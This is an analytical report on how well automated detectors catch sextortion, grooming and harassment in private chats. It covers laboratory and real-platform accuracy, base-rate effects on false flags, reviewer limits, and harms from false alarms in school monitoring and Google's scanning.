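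Text classifiers could help once threats begin. Thorn sells platforms a classifier meant to detect sextortion, among other things. Repeated threats should be relatively easy for such software to detect, but the opening messages are much harder to tell from ordinary flirting.

In December 2026, Meta announced that it would alert parents when their teenager interacts with an account tied to sextortion, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta will alert parents if their teens interact with an Instagram account*. A parent might then step in before the child pays. However, fear and embarrassment already stop many teenagers from asking for help, and some may hide their chats more carefully if they expect an alert.

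### Do these measures reduce extortion?

According to Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025), teenagers blocked accounts 1 million times in June 2025 after seeing a safety notice, and reported another 1 million. Over 40% of the blurred images that people received that month stayed blurred. In May, people who saw a warning before forwarding a suspected nude decided against it about 45% of the time. Meta also reported that 99% of people had kept nudity protection on, but this mostly reflects the default setting.

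None of these numbers measures how much extortion the features prevented. Meta did not publish a comparison with similar users who saw no warnings, and some people would have blocked the account or kept the picture to themselves anyway. Meta is the only source for these figures so far, and it does not claim a specific reduction in sextortion.

Outside testers have mostly checked whether the features work at all. Fairplay (2025), a children's advocacy group, reviewed Instagram's teen safety tools with the former Meta employee Arturo Béjar, academics and other campaigners. They judged 64% of the tools ineffective and found that only 17% worked as Meta had described. The review covered 47 tools, and Meta replied that it misrepresented the company's efforts, according to TribLive. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council tested 86 advertised child safety features on four platforms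 and classed 51 as broken, missing or too hard to find. On Snapchat, their adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction. Both tests covered child safety features in general, so they are weak evidence about any single measure against sextortion.

Reports of sextortion have kept rising. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) concluded that recent changes by technology companies had not stopped the surge and that some had made young people more vulnerable. The rise does not prove that the measures failed, because better detection and new reporting duties also produce more reports. Settling this would require comparing users with and without a feature, and Meta is best placed to do that.

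Accuracy figures for extortion alone are also scarce. Yubo reported to the European Commission 3,742 cases of solicitation in the EU in 2024, but did not say how many involved extortion. NCMEC counts sextortion as online enticement, a category that also covers grooming.

### Harassment between teenagers

Much coercion comes from people the victim knows. In Thorn's survey, 36% of victims knew the offender in person, and about half of those victims said the offender was a current or former romantic partner. Signals such as a new account or a foreign location are of little use in these cases. A former boyfriend may have had his account for years, and the victim probably follows him.

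*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* tested how well language models detect harassment of teenagers, rather than sextortion or abuse between adults. It used real private chats, which researchers seldom obtain. The team collected 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 people aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. Two annotators labeled each of 14,604 messages after reading the ten before it, and a third settled disagreements.

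The annotators gave the same label to 97.2% of messages, which sounds like strong agreement but is not. Almost all the messages were harmless, so two people who labelled nearly everything harmless would agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The study's kappa was 0.112, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 96.8% agreement. People therefore disagreed about which messages were harassment even when they had some context, so any score for the software depends on whose judgement decided the final labels.

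The software used a language model, Llama 4 Scout, in two stages. In the first stage, the model received a message and the 50 before it, and gave a label with a short reason. If the label was harassment, the model checked it again in the second stage, with instructions to be more cautious. The team compared this method with a widely used toxicity classifier and with a group of 30 classifiers that voted. The team removed the donors' own messages and three messages it had used as examples, which left 7,525 for testing, of which 40 were harassment.

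| Method | Harassing messages found, of 40 | False alarms, of 7,485 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, two stages | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| 30 classifiers voting | 16 | 82 | 16% |
| Toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 | 9% |

The language model found the most harassment, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong, even after the second stage cut its false alarms from 156 to 109. The researchers suspect that the second stage also made it miss indirect harassment, such as contempt for someone the message does not name. The model would probably do somewhat worse on new chats, because the researchers refined its instructions using its results on the same labelled messages. However, some of the false alarms may be messages that other annotators would have called harassment.

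The team also tried a response that does not involve reporting to anyone. A language model wrote replies for the victims in 100 cases, and three evaluators compared them with the teenagers' original responses without knowing which were which. They generally found the model's replies more helpful. The evaluators often disagreed at first (average kappa 0.28) and reached near-complete agreement only after four meetings to discuss the cases. The replies were not sent, so the study does not show that they would have stopped anyone.

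### Coercive control in partners' messages

Extortion can be a way to control a partner. In Thorn's survey, 25% of victims said the offender wanted them to stay in or return to a relationship, and 14% of all victims complied. Among victims who knew the offender in person, 36% faced this demand and 25% complied. The survey covered only threats made to minors, so it doesn't measure how common this is between adults.

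There is little research on detecting coercive control in adults' messages. The harassment study is a better guide than the research tool SafeSpeech to how detection software might perform on real private chats. Its results are discouraging, because most of the harassment it looked for was openly hostile, while coercive control can be polite and therefore harder to detect.

A threat can depend on things that the sender and recipient both know but that don't appear in the chat. For example, a stranger would read "Lovely evening for a walk" as small talk. But if a woman receives it from her former partner just after coming home from a walk alone that she told nobody about, it means he is watching her. A reminder about a picture he holds, or a phrase he used before he last hit her, is a threat for the same reason.

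Processing more messages helps only if the missing facts are somewhere in the conversation. The model in the harassment study had 50 earlier messages, but no number of messages would reveal a phone call or an assault that neither person has written about. A human reviewer would lack the same information and might well dismiss a correct flag. Missing context can also cause false alarms, as when friends insult each other as a joke.

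Coercive control leaves almost the opposite kind of evidence from financial sextortion. A stranger who blackmails a boy for money has to make the threat explicit, so the chat contains most of the evidence even if it is short. A controlling partner may send thousands of messages without needing to spell out a threat.

The recipient of an extortion message usually understands it, which is an argument for relying on victims' own reports. But in Thorn's survey, only 24% of victims had reported the offender to a platform, while 44% had blocked the offender online and 16% had never told anyone.

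## How accurate are the detectors?

Published test scores for grooming detectors are high, but most come from the same set of old chat logs, in which adult volunteers played the children. Yubo and Roblox have published some results from real conversations, but these do not include recall, so they do not show how much grooming the software missed.

### Laboratory scores

Researchers have tested grooming detectors often enough for Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, to average the results of 26 studies published since 2012. Their averages for three of the methods were:

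| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 92% | 81% | 78% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 86% | 74% |
| Random forest | 81% | 99% | 25% |

The neural network is a multilayer perceptron, a simple type. A support vector machine is trained to find the boundary that best separates grooming from harmless examples, and a random forest combines the predictions of many small decision trees. The team called the neural network the most accurate method, although two others averaged 94% and 95% in fewer studies. The team preferred the support vector machine overall because its precision and recall were both fairly high, though it missed about one grooming chat in four. The random forest missed three in four, but almost every chat it flagged was grooming.

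The European Commission cited the 92% average accuracy in its report on voluntary scanning as an example of what detectors can reach. The figure is hard to interpret because it has no clear baseline. As the earlier example showed, software that never flagged anything would be about 97% accurate on PAN12, but many studies used only part of PAN12 or added other chats, so the share of grooming varied from test to test.

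Only one study reported specificity, the share of harmless chats that the software correctly leaves alone. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate, so that rate is unpublished for nearly all of this research. Precision is not a substitute, because it depends on the share of test chats that are grooming. A detector with the support vector machine's average precision and recall would have wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the harmless chats if 3% of the chats in its test were grooming, but about 12% if half were.

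Results also varied widely between studies. F1 scores for the support vector machine ranged from 0.47 in a study of chats on MovieStarPlanet, an online game, to 0.98 in a study of PAN12. This gap would be consistent with PAN12 being easier than a real platform, but it is a single comparison and the two studies may have differed in other ways. The team estimated that nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences in data and method rather than chance, so an average such as 92% doesn't predict how well a detector would work on any particular service.

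Scores on PAN12 have since come close to the maximum. Hamm and McKeever trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model from Meta, to pick out the groomers in PAN12, and it reached an F1 of 0.99. Several earlier teams had reached between 0.97 and 0.99, so PAN12 can no longer separate good detectors from better ones. Hamm and McKeever also found that chats in which the groomer's tone was negative were harder to tell from harmless ones than friendly chats, which is discouraging for efforts to detect pressure and threats.

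### What the test chats contain

One reason for the high scores may be that the grooming and harmless chats in PAN12 come from different sources. The grooming chats come from Perverted Justice, an American group whose volunteers posed as children online to expose offenders. The harmless ones come from public chat rooms and from Omegle, a website that paired strangers for anonymous conversations. Software could therefore score well by learning to tell the sources apart, even if it learned nothing about grooming.

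The compilers labelled Omegle chats harmless because of where they came from, without checking each one. Hamm and McKeever warn that some of these chats may contain grooming. A few of the "false alarms" in published tests may therefore have been correct.

Decoys behave differently from children. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the volunteers often tried to get offenders to write explicitly and arrange a meeting, which real victims don't do. The team also cites research finding that the logs lack overt persuasion and sexual extortion. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) adds that the logs contain few offenders who spend little time on seduction and switch victims if they don't quickly get what they want. If ECPAT is right that offenders now look for quick leverage, the logs mostly lack the type of offender that matters most today. A score on these logs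 also can't show how well software would detect financial sextortion.

The test's harmless conversations also have gaps. They include sexual conversations between consenting adults, which are hard and useful test cases because they resemble grooming. But they come from chat rooms for strangers, so they include few exchanges between parents and children, teenage couples or old friends, which make up much of what people send privately. The test therefore can't show whether a detector would handle such exchanges better than cybersex, or would mistake a grandparent's affection or a 15-year-old's first relationship for grooming.

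According to Hamm and McKeever, researchers also commonly keep only conversations between two people who each sent at least seven messages. This filter makes sense for research on finished chats, but the resulting scores do not apply to group chats or to the first few minutes of contact.

Length also distinguishes grooming chats from harmless ones in the test data. PANC, a collection Vogt and colleagues assembled for testing early detection, combines harmless chats from PAN12 with complete decoy chats. In the test set An and colleagues drew from it, the harmless chats average 36 messages and the grooming chats 2,050. The harmless chats are fragments because PAN12 splits conversations into pieces of no more than 150 messages. A program that ignored the words and raised a warning at message 151 would flag no harmless chats and catch most of the groomers.

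None of the published detectors works that way, but the difference in length helps even a detector that ignores it, because the detector has about 36 chances to make a mistake in a harmless chat and about 2,050 chances to catch a groomer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of 36-message chats, and false alarms are equally likely at any point. It would then wrongly flag about 44% of 2,050-message chats between friends. The real figure would probably be lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in certain kinds of conversation. Still, a false positive rate measured on fragments is likely to be too low for the long conversations people have on messaging apps.

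### How the mix of chats changes the score

Chehbouni and colleagues are among the few who reported false positive rates. They trained one detector in the usual way, on chats gathered in one place, and another by federated learning, in which each user's device trains the model on that user's chats and sends back only the changes to the model, so the chats never leave the device. The team simulated the devices and used PANC for both versions.

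| Detector | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 62% | 95% | 7% | 0.63 |
| Federated | 79% | 85% | 3% | 0.64 |
| Central, stricter threshold | 88% | 83% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Federated, stricter threshold | 89% | 78% | 1% | 0.61 |

At the original thresholds, the federated detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more grooming, so it is hard to say which was better. The comparison is fairer at the stricter thresholds, where both detectors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chats. There, the central detector caught 83% of grooming and the federated one 78%, although the federated one warned slightly earlier. On this evidence, keeping chats on users' devices during training lowers recall by about five percentage points.

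The 1% results are somewhat optimistic because the team used the test chats themselves to choose the thresholds that produced that rate. A company has to choose its threshold before it sees new chats, so its rate could be higher. Training data also mattered a great deal. A third detector, trained only on a small shared set of examples, still wrongly flagged 9% of harmless chats at its strictest setting.

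Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy by itself, since an attacker can sometimes recover training text from a model. The team therefore tried adding random noise at different points. When each device added noise to its representation of the text, recall fell from 85% to 64%, so the detector missed about another fifth of the grooming chats. When the server added noise to the combined updates, recall was 86% and the false positive rate stayed at 3%, but users must trust the server in that version.

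The precision figures in the table apply only to a test set in which 11% of the examples are grooming. An and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They tested their reinforcement learning detector twice, the second time after removing about 94% of the harmless chats:

| Test set | Grooming chats | Harmless chats | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 69 | 11,733 | 47.5% | 98.3% |
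| Reduced to 10 to 1 | 69 | 690 | 81.9% | 98.3% |

Both rows describe the same software. With fewer harmless chats, it produced fewer false alarms, so precision rose from under half to more than four fifths. Recall did not change because it depends only on the grooming chats.

These numbers follow the team's strict rule that a warning counts as correct only if it comes at a risky message. Rough counts for the full set can be worked out from the published percentages. The detector warned at a risky message in 59 of the 69 grooming chats, warned at some other message in nine, and missed one. It also flagged about 56 harmless chats (0.5%). The recall of 98.3% leaves out the nine badly timed warnings and would be 86% if they counted as misses. By the older standard, which accepts a warning at any message, the detector caught 68 of 69. With so few grooming chats, either figure could be off by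 several points.

The mix of chats also explains why two papers reported very different precision. Vogt and colleagues tested their best detector on ten harmless chats for every grooming chat and reported a precision of 82%. An and colleagues reran that type of detector on the full set, counting any warning in a grooming chat as correct, and found a precision of only 21.5%. The rerun implies about 250 false alarms among 11,733 harmless chats, a rate of roughly 2%. With ten harmless chats for every grooming chat, that rate gives a precision of 82%, so the detector seems to have performed about equally well in both papers.

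### Real victims, newer models and other languages

Researchers rarely get access to chats with real victims. Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, compared groomers' conversations with real victims, with decoys and with police officers posing as children. People had already scored short passages on 12 tactics, such as secrecy or compliments, as absent (0), partly present (0.5) or present (1). The sum was the passage's risk score. The team trained a separate language model for each of the three types of conversation to predict the risk score from the text.

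Overall, the three models did about equally well. In the highest-risk passages, however, the average squared error was 9.10 for real victims, 7.76 for decoys and 6.59 for police officers. The square roots give typical errors of about 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 tactics. The differences between groups are moderate, but all three errors are large. The team found that many of the misjudged passages contained no sexual language and that the groomer was applying pressure indirectly.

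This is a reason to doubt scores from decoy chats, but it does not show how far they would fall on a real service. Bihani and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same group, whereas a company relying on public data would train on decoy chats and then use the model on real children's chats. The study also had no harmless chats, so it gives neither recall nor a false positive rate.

Most tests of newer language models on real conversations have covered broader categories than grooming. In the two tests already described, the best model reached an F1 of about 0.44 on Roblox's public game chat, and Llama 4 Scout reached about 0.28 on teenagers' private messages. Both scores are far below the 0.99 on PAN12, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that grooming detectors would do as badly in real chats. None of these tests used the strongest models of 2026, which may understand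 indirect language much better. Nobody seems to have published a grooming test of those models.

Performance in languages other than English is even less clear. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems on hate speech in 11 languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two recent multilingual language models built for moderation. The test used pairs of similar-looking cases, one hateful and one harmless, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used affectionately by members of the group it targets. The researchers measured how reliably each system ranked the hateful case above the harmless one, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers.

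The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. Sabadin and colleagues also found that counting only false positives can make the language a system understands worst look the most fairly treated. A system that recognises almost nothing in a language flags few innocent people, but it also fails to protect anyone.

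Grooming might transfer between languages better than hate speech does. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that acts such as asking for secrecy, demanding money or isolating someone recur everywhere, even though the words differ. They present this as a hypothesis, because they know of no public test set, in any language, that pairs grooming messages with harmless ones that look the same. Such pairs would be very useful. A request to keep something from a parent may come from a groomer, or from an older brother planning a surprise present, and only the rest of the conversation and the relationship can settle which. (Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq AB.)

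Dialects cause problems within English too. A 2019 study reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Chehbouni and colleagues fear a similar bias in grooming detectors. If companies train the detectors on chats from criminal convictions, and some groups are convicted disproportionately, the software could learn to associate those groups' way of writing with abuse. Researchers can't check for this with the decoy collections, which don't record enough detail about who the writers were.

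### Results from real services

The only error figures for grooming in the European Commission's report come from Yubo, where 20% of flags were rejected in 2023 and 13% in 2024. These rates also cover new abuse images, but they probably mostly reflect grooming, because solicitation made up more than four fifths of the cases Yubo identified in the EU in 2024.

A precision of 87% is surprisingly high for a real service, where groomers are presumably much rarer than in An and colleagues' test set. Yubo may have a better detector, or use signals beyond the chat text. It may define solicitation broadly, or its moderators may tend to agree with the software. It may also set a high threshold, and so flag only the most obvious cases and miss subtler groomers.

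The improvement from 20% to 13% is ambiguous in the same way. Yubo suspended 6,780 EU accounts for soliciting or exploiting children in 2023 and identified 3,742 cases of solicitation in 2024. A stricter threshold would produce both fewer wrong flags and fewer cases, but so would better software combined with a fall in the number of groomers on Yubo, perhaps because the company had removed so many the year before. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, since the first is of accounts and the second is of cases. Yubo could resolve much of this ambiguity by publishing its threshold changes and an estimate of recall.

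Roblox has published neither the share of Sentinel's flags that reviewers reject nor the share of groomers it misses. According to Roblox, Sentinel contributed to about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. That number depends on the size of the platform and the amount of grooming on it, as well as the quality of the software. The reports were also made after human review, so the total doesn't show how many harmless chats the reviewers read first.

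Roblox credits Sentinel with 35% of detected cases, but that figure is not Sentinel's recall, which is the share of all cases it finds. If Roblox detected 1,000 cases, Sentinel found 350 of them. Its recall would be 28% if the platform had 1,250 cases in total and 3.5% if it had 10,000. The 35% figure can also rise without Sentinel improving, for example if users complain less.

Roblox could better estimate Sentinel's recall with information it probably has, by checking how often Sentinel had already flagged offenders who came to light in other ways, through a child's complaint or a police request. This would still miss grooming that nobody noticed. To measure that, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If one chat in 10,000 involved grooming, they would need to read 100,000 private chats to find about ten cases, which would be expensive and intrusive.

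Some outside evidence suggests that Roblox misses cases. Kaushik and colleagues recorded public game chat after the company's filter had masked the text it flagged. The filter had therefore left the 54 blocks they confirmed as grooming visible to other players. But Sentinel works separately from the filter and passes suspicious accounts to reviewers without necessarily hiding their messages, so some of the senders may already have been under investigation. The researchers could not check this. They also recorded only four games, partly in 2024, and Sentinel started late that year.

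Families and others have sued Roblox in the United States. Kaushik and colleagues describe the lawsuits as raising concerns about how well its moderation stops grooming and attempts to move children to other apps. An allegation that the company failed to protect a child is not proof that a detector missed the chat. The grooming may have happened before Sentinel existed or after the conversation had moved to another app. Sentinel may also have flagged the account, with reviewers acting too late or not at all. Even a court finding that the software missed a groomer would prove only that its recall is below 100%, which nobody disputes. The lawsuits involve only children whom the system allegedly failed, and Roblox's figures count only the cases it caught, so combining them would not produce a detection rate. Court proceedings could still help if they force the company to disclose its internal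 error rates.

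## How many harmless chats are flagged for each harmful one?

Suppose a service scans a million chats and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are grooming. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true one. Suppose also that the detector performs like the stricter federated version that Chehbouni and colleagues tested, with a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 78 of the 100 grooming chats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 128 harmless chats for each harmful one. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

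The same detector had a precision of 89% in the laboratory, because 11% of the examples there were grooming. The general formula is:

false flags per true flag = (false positive rate / recall) × (harmless chats / harmful chats)

Here that is (0.01 / 0.78) × 9,999, or about 128.

Yubo's moderators confirmed 87% of flags in 2024. To match that precision, the service could raise only 11.7 false flags alongside its 78 true ones, a false positive rate of about 1 in 86,000, which is more than 800 times lower than 1%. With a false positive rate of 1% and the same recall, precision would reach 87% only if about one chat in 13 were grooming. That isn't plausible for Yubo, so its system must either make far fewer mistakes per chat or examine only a small, suspicious part of the traffic.

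*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that labels people awaiting trial as likely to commit violence. Studies validating such software usually report how well it ranks people, but rarely its precision at the threshold courts use. Research on grooming detectors similarly lacks false positive rates.

### Changing the base rate

With the same detector, the result depends almost entirely on how common grooming is:

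| Share of chats that are grooming | True flags per million chats | False flags per million chats | False flags for each true one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 1,282 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 128 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 13 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 1.3 | 44% |
| 1 in 10 | 78,000 | 9,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Better software reduces false alarms, but not enough when grooming is rare. The detector that An and colleagues trained caught nearly all the grooming chats and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 chats involved grooming, it would still raise about 48 false flags for each true one.

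Large language models have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether they could spot hidden manipulation in AI-generated text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was precise when manipulation was common in the test, but its precision fell sharply when only 5% of the texts were manipulative. Even that 5% is 500 times the base rate in the example above. Stronger models now exist and the task was not grooming, so the result doesn't show how well a 2026 model would do on children's chats.

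A service can raise the base rate by scanning only the chats where grooming is more common. Suppose it scans only chats in which an adult writes to a child for the first time, and these make up 20,000 of the million chats but include 70 of the 100 grooming ones. The base rate rises to 1 in 286. The same detector would now flag 55 grooming chats and 199 harmless ones, or fewer than four false flags for each true one. The other 980,000 chats would stay unscanned, but the service would miss 23 grooming chats that it would catch by scanning everything.

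These numbers are also invented and probably optimistic. An adult's first messages to an unfamiliar child may resemble grooming more than most chats do, which would raise the false positive rate. The filter also depends on knowing people's ages, which groomers lie about, and on the groomer being new to the child, when often the child already knows them.

Scanning only chats that a user has reported would raise the base rate further. If one reported chat in ten were grooming, nine flags in ten would be right, as in the last row of the table. But most of the sextortion victims in Thorn's survey had never reported the offender to a platform, so scanning only reported chats would miss many victims.

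### Moving the threshold

A company that wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold for flagging chats, but it will then miss more grooming. The European Commission accepts that companies can choose the balance that suits their service.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes the trade-off in systems that flag anyone who matches a set number of attributes. As that number rises, false flags fall very quickly. True flags hardly fall at first, but they also drop quickly once the system requires more matches than a typical real target has. Precision therefore improves more slowly than the fall in false flags alone would suggest.

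The same idea can be applied to chats. Suppose a detector counts warning signs, such as a request for secrecy. A harmless chat contains one on average and a grooming chat six, and the counts vary randomly around those averages (in a Poisson distribution). For a million chats, 100 of them grooming, the results would be:

| Signs needed for a flag | Grooming chats flagged, of 100 | Harmless chats flagged | Precision |
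|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 18,986 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 71 | 3,659 | 2% |
| 6 | 55 | 594 | 9% |
| 7 | 39 | 83 | 32% |
| 8 | 26 | 10 | 71% |
| 9 | 15 | 1 | 93% |

With a threshold of nine signs, the company could truthfully report that more than nine in ten of its flags were correct, but it would miss 85 of the 100 grooming chats.

Real detectors would do worse than this at strict thresholds, because warning signs are not independent of each other. A couple who are flirting may also swap photos, arrange to meet and ask each other to keep the relationship quiet. Raising the threshold removes chats that looked suspicious by chance, but the detector would still flag chats like this couple's.

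The best threshold depends on what a flag leads to. If it only triggers a warning on the child's own screen, a company might reasonably accept thousands of false alarms to reach 71 children instead of 39. If it leads to a police report, even 83 wrong flags for 39 right ones would be far too many. A company can also set a low threshold for warnings and a high one for reports.

### What school records show

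Platforms publish very little about their false alarms. The closest public evidence on text alerts about minors comes from American schools, whose records journalists can request. Many schools use software from companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. The software looks mainly for signs of suicide, violence and bullying. Those signs are probably much more common than signs of grooming, so a grooming detector of the same quality would raise more false alarms for each true one.

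The clearest figures come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle's software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The software also deleted photographs from a class's online storage after wrongly detecting nudity, and the students had to use their own backups to show the mistake. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

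Lawrence's two false alerts for each useful one are far fewer than 128, but that is the error rate after one review by Gaggle's employees, who check what the software flags before the company alerts a school. The figure also depends on the officials' judgement of what counts as a nonissue, and it cannot include students in danger whom the software missed.

False alarms can also affect many students even when each one is minor. Bryan and Lurye (2025) reported in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert within a year. At one arts school, about one in four students were. Many alerts were serious, but others concerned an essay about the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends. The records do not include a count of false alarms.

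Other evidence is less precise. Prince and a co-author analysed tens of thousands of GoGuardian results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and concluded that false positives heavily outweighed correct judgements, but those results concerned web pages, not conversations. According to Axios' *Behind Minneapolis Public Schools' surveillance program* (2021), reporters from The 74, an education news site, examined 1,300 records of Gaggle's use in Minneapolis. Hundreds of them suggested imminent danger, and nearly a third of the incident reports over six months referred to self-harm, according to an extract in Giving Compass.

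Schools defend the software by saying the true alerts justify the false ones. Officials in Lawrence credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In another district, a middle school student who was possibly a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a monitored account because the student knew staff would read them. A counsellor in Vancouver thought even a false alarm gave her a chance to meet a student she didn't know. Gaggle claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in one year, according to Education Week (2021), but it counted every case in which it flagged a clear suicide plan or a school credited it with saving a life. Some of those students might have been safe without the alert.

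The counsellor's argument holds only if the response to a flag is mild. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let them speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

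Private platforms can cause the same harm. Lurye also reported that, according to a teenage girl's lawyer, Snapchat's detection software flagged a joke the girl made about school shootings in a private story. Snapchat alerted the FBI, and the girl was arrested within hours.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

If every harmless chat had the same 1% chance of being flagged, someone with 50 such chats a year would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, most people would probably have none, while people whose ordinary conversations resemble grooming could have several.

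Two 16-year-olds in a consenting relationship, for example, may send each other sexual messages, ask for pictures and hide all of it from their parents. Software that doesn't have access to their ages, or doesn't use them, may barely distinguish these chats from an adult's approach to a child. A flag could reveal the relationship to a moderator, to parents or to the police.

People who describe their own abuse are also at risk of being flagged, because they repeat what the abuser said or did. In Vancouver, Gaggle alerted staff when a student asked a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" The alert may have brought help, but it also passed on a question the student had chosen not to ask an adult. Monitoring can also discourage people it never flags from looking up personal questions. A student in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions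 about her period, after she learned that her district used Gaggle.

The study that Sabadin and colleagues cite measured bias against speakers of African American English in offensive-language classifiers. A grooming detector might have the same bias, but nobody seems to have tested one for it.

For LGBTQ students, there are documented cases but no error rates. Privacy International's *School monitoring software flags LGBTQ+ content as "pornographic"* describes administrators in Minneapolis telling parents that Gaggle had flagged their children's writing for using the words "gay" and "lesbian". In Vancouver, the alerts potentially outed at least six students to school officials. These cases show serious harm, which can include outing a child to a hostile family. Without a comparison, they don't show that the software flags LGBTQ students more often than others who write about similar things.

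The risk to sex workers is a reasonable concern but has not yet been shown. Chehbouni and colleagues expect detectors to make mistakes most often in sexual or intimate conversations, and think sex workers, LGBTQ people and people who date online are likely to be harmed. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) similarly lists more false positives for Black students and excessive discipline of disabled students as potential harms, but it examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies, so it could not measure either.

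Measuring these biases would require harmless chats from each group. Services rarely know which users are gay or do sex work, and a list of them would be dangerous. A company could instead ask volunteers from these groups to donate chats for testing, just as some teenagers have donated theirs for research on harassment.

### The father whom Google reported

The best-known false accusation by a scanning system involved images rather than text. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes a San Francisco father it calls Mark, who photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 to track the problem. His wife then arranged a video appointment, and a nurse asked for pictures so the doctor could review them beforehand. Mark's phone automatically backed up the photos to Google, whose classifier for new abuse images flagged them. Two days later,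 Google disabled his account.

Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, which was with Google's mobile service, so he could not receive the security codes he needed for other accounts. Google reported him to NCMEC. San Francisco police then obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark to tell him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked.

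A father in Houston had almost the same experience that week, and police cleared him as well. Google stood by both decisions, and neither man recovered his account, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. NCMEC counted both boys among the "over 4,260 potential new child victims" of 2021, so false alarms can end up in the statistics that companies and charities use to show that scanning works.

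These cases do not provide an error rate. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021 under its rules against child abuse material. Most of those decisions may well have been right.

Both the software and a human reviewer got this case wrong. Google told Gizmodo that its child safety experts review flagged content and consult paediatricians so that they can recognise medical photos. Its head of child safety operations later said that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. The reviewers did not know why he had taken them. Similarly, a moderator reading a flagged chat may not know that two people are a couple or that a message is an old joke between them.

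### How much can human reviewers fix?

Supporters of scanning can fairly reply that a flag is not an accusation. If moderators dismiss the 9,999 harmless chats in the example, nothing happens to those users, and they may never learn they were flagged. In the Commission's view, human review lets a company set its detector to miss fewer harmful chats, because reviewers can remove the extra false alarms.

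When grooming is rare, reviewers would have to be extraordinarily accurate for human review to work. If they dismissed 99% of the harmless chats and confirmed 90% of the grooming ones, they would correctly identify 70 groomers but wrongly identify 100 innocent people as groomers. For 87% of their confirmed cases to be correct, they could wrongly confirm only about 10 of the 9,999 harmless chats. That may be possible where most false alarms are obvious, such as a homework essay, but it is much harder when the two sides of a chat look the same to an outsider.

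Reviewers also get tired, and people who search for something rare tend to overlook it when it does appear. A moderator who has dismissed 128 harmless chats in a row may dismiss the next chat too quickly. If the detector's flags are usually right, the moderator learns to trust them and becomes more likely to accept a false alarm.

Someone still has to read the chat to dismiss a false flag. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against chat scanning, objects that company moderators view the private communications of thousands of innocent users. Yubo's figures imply about 2,600 wrong flags in the EU over 2023 and 2024, if every case it acted on began with an automatic flag. Reviewers can also look beyond the flagged item. In Mark's case, according to EFF, Google employees looked through his entire collection of family photos.

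The copies that reviewers use create another risk. Gaggle saved a screenshot of whatever triggered each alert, and the links to the screenshots had no password protection. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for records, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with the names still on them. Gaggle now requires an account to view screenshots older than 72 hours.

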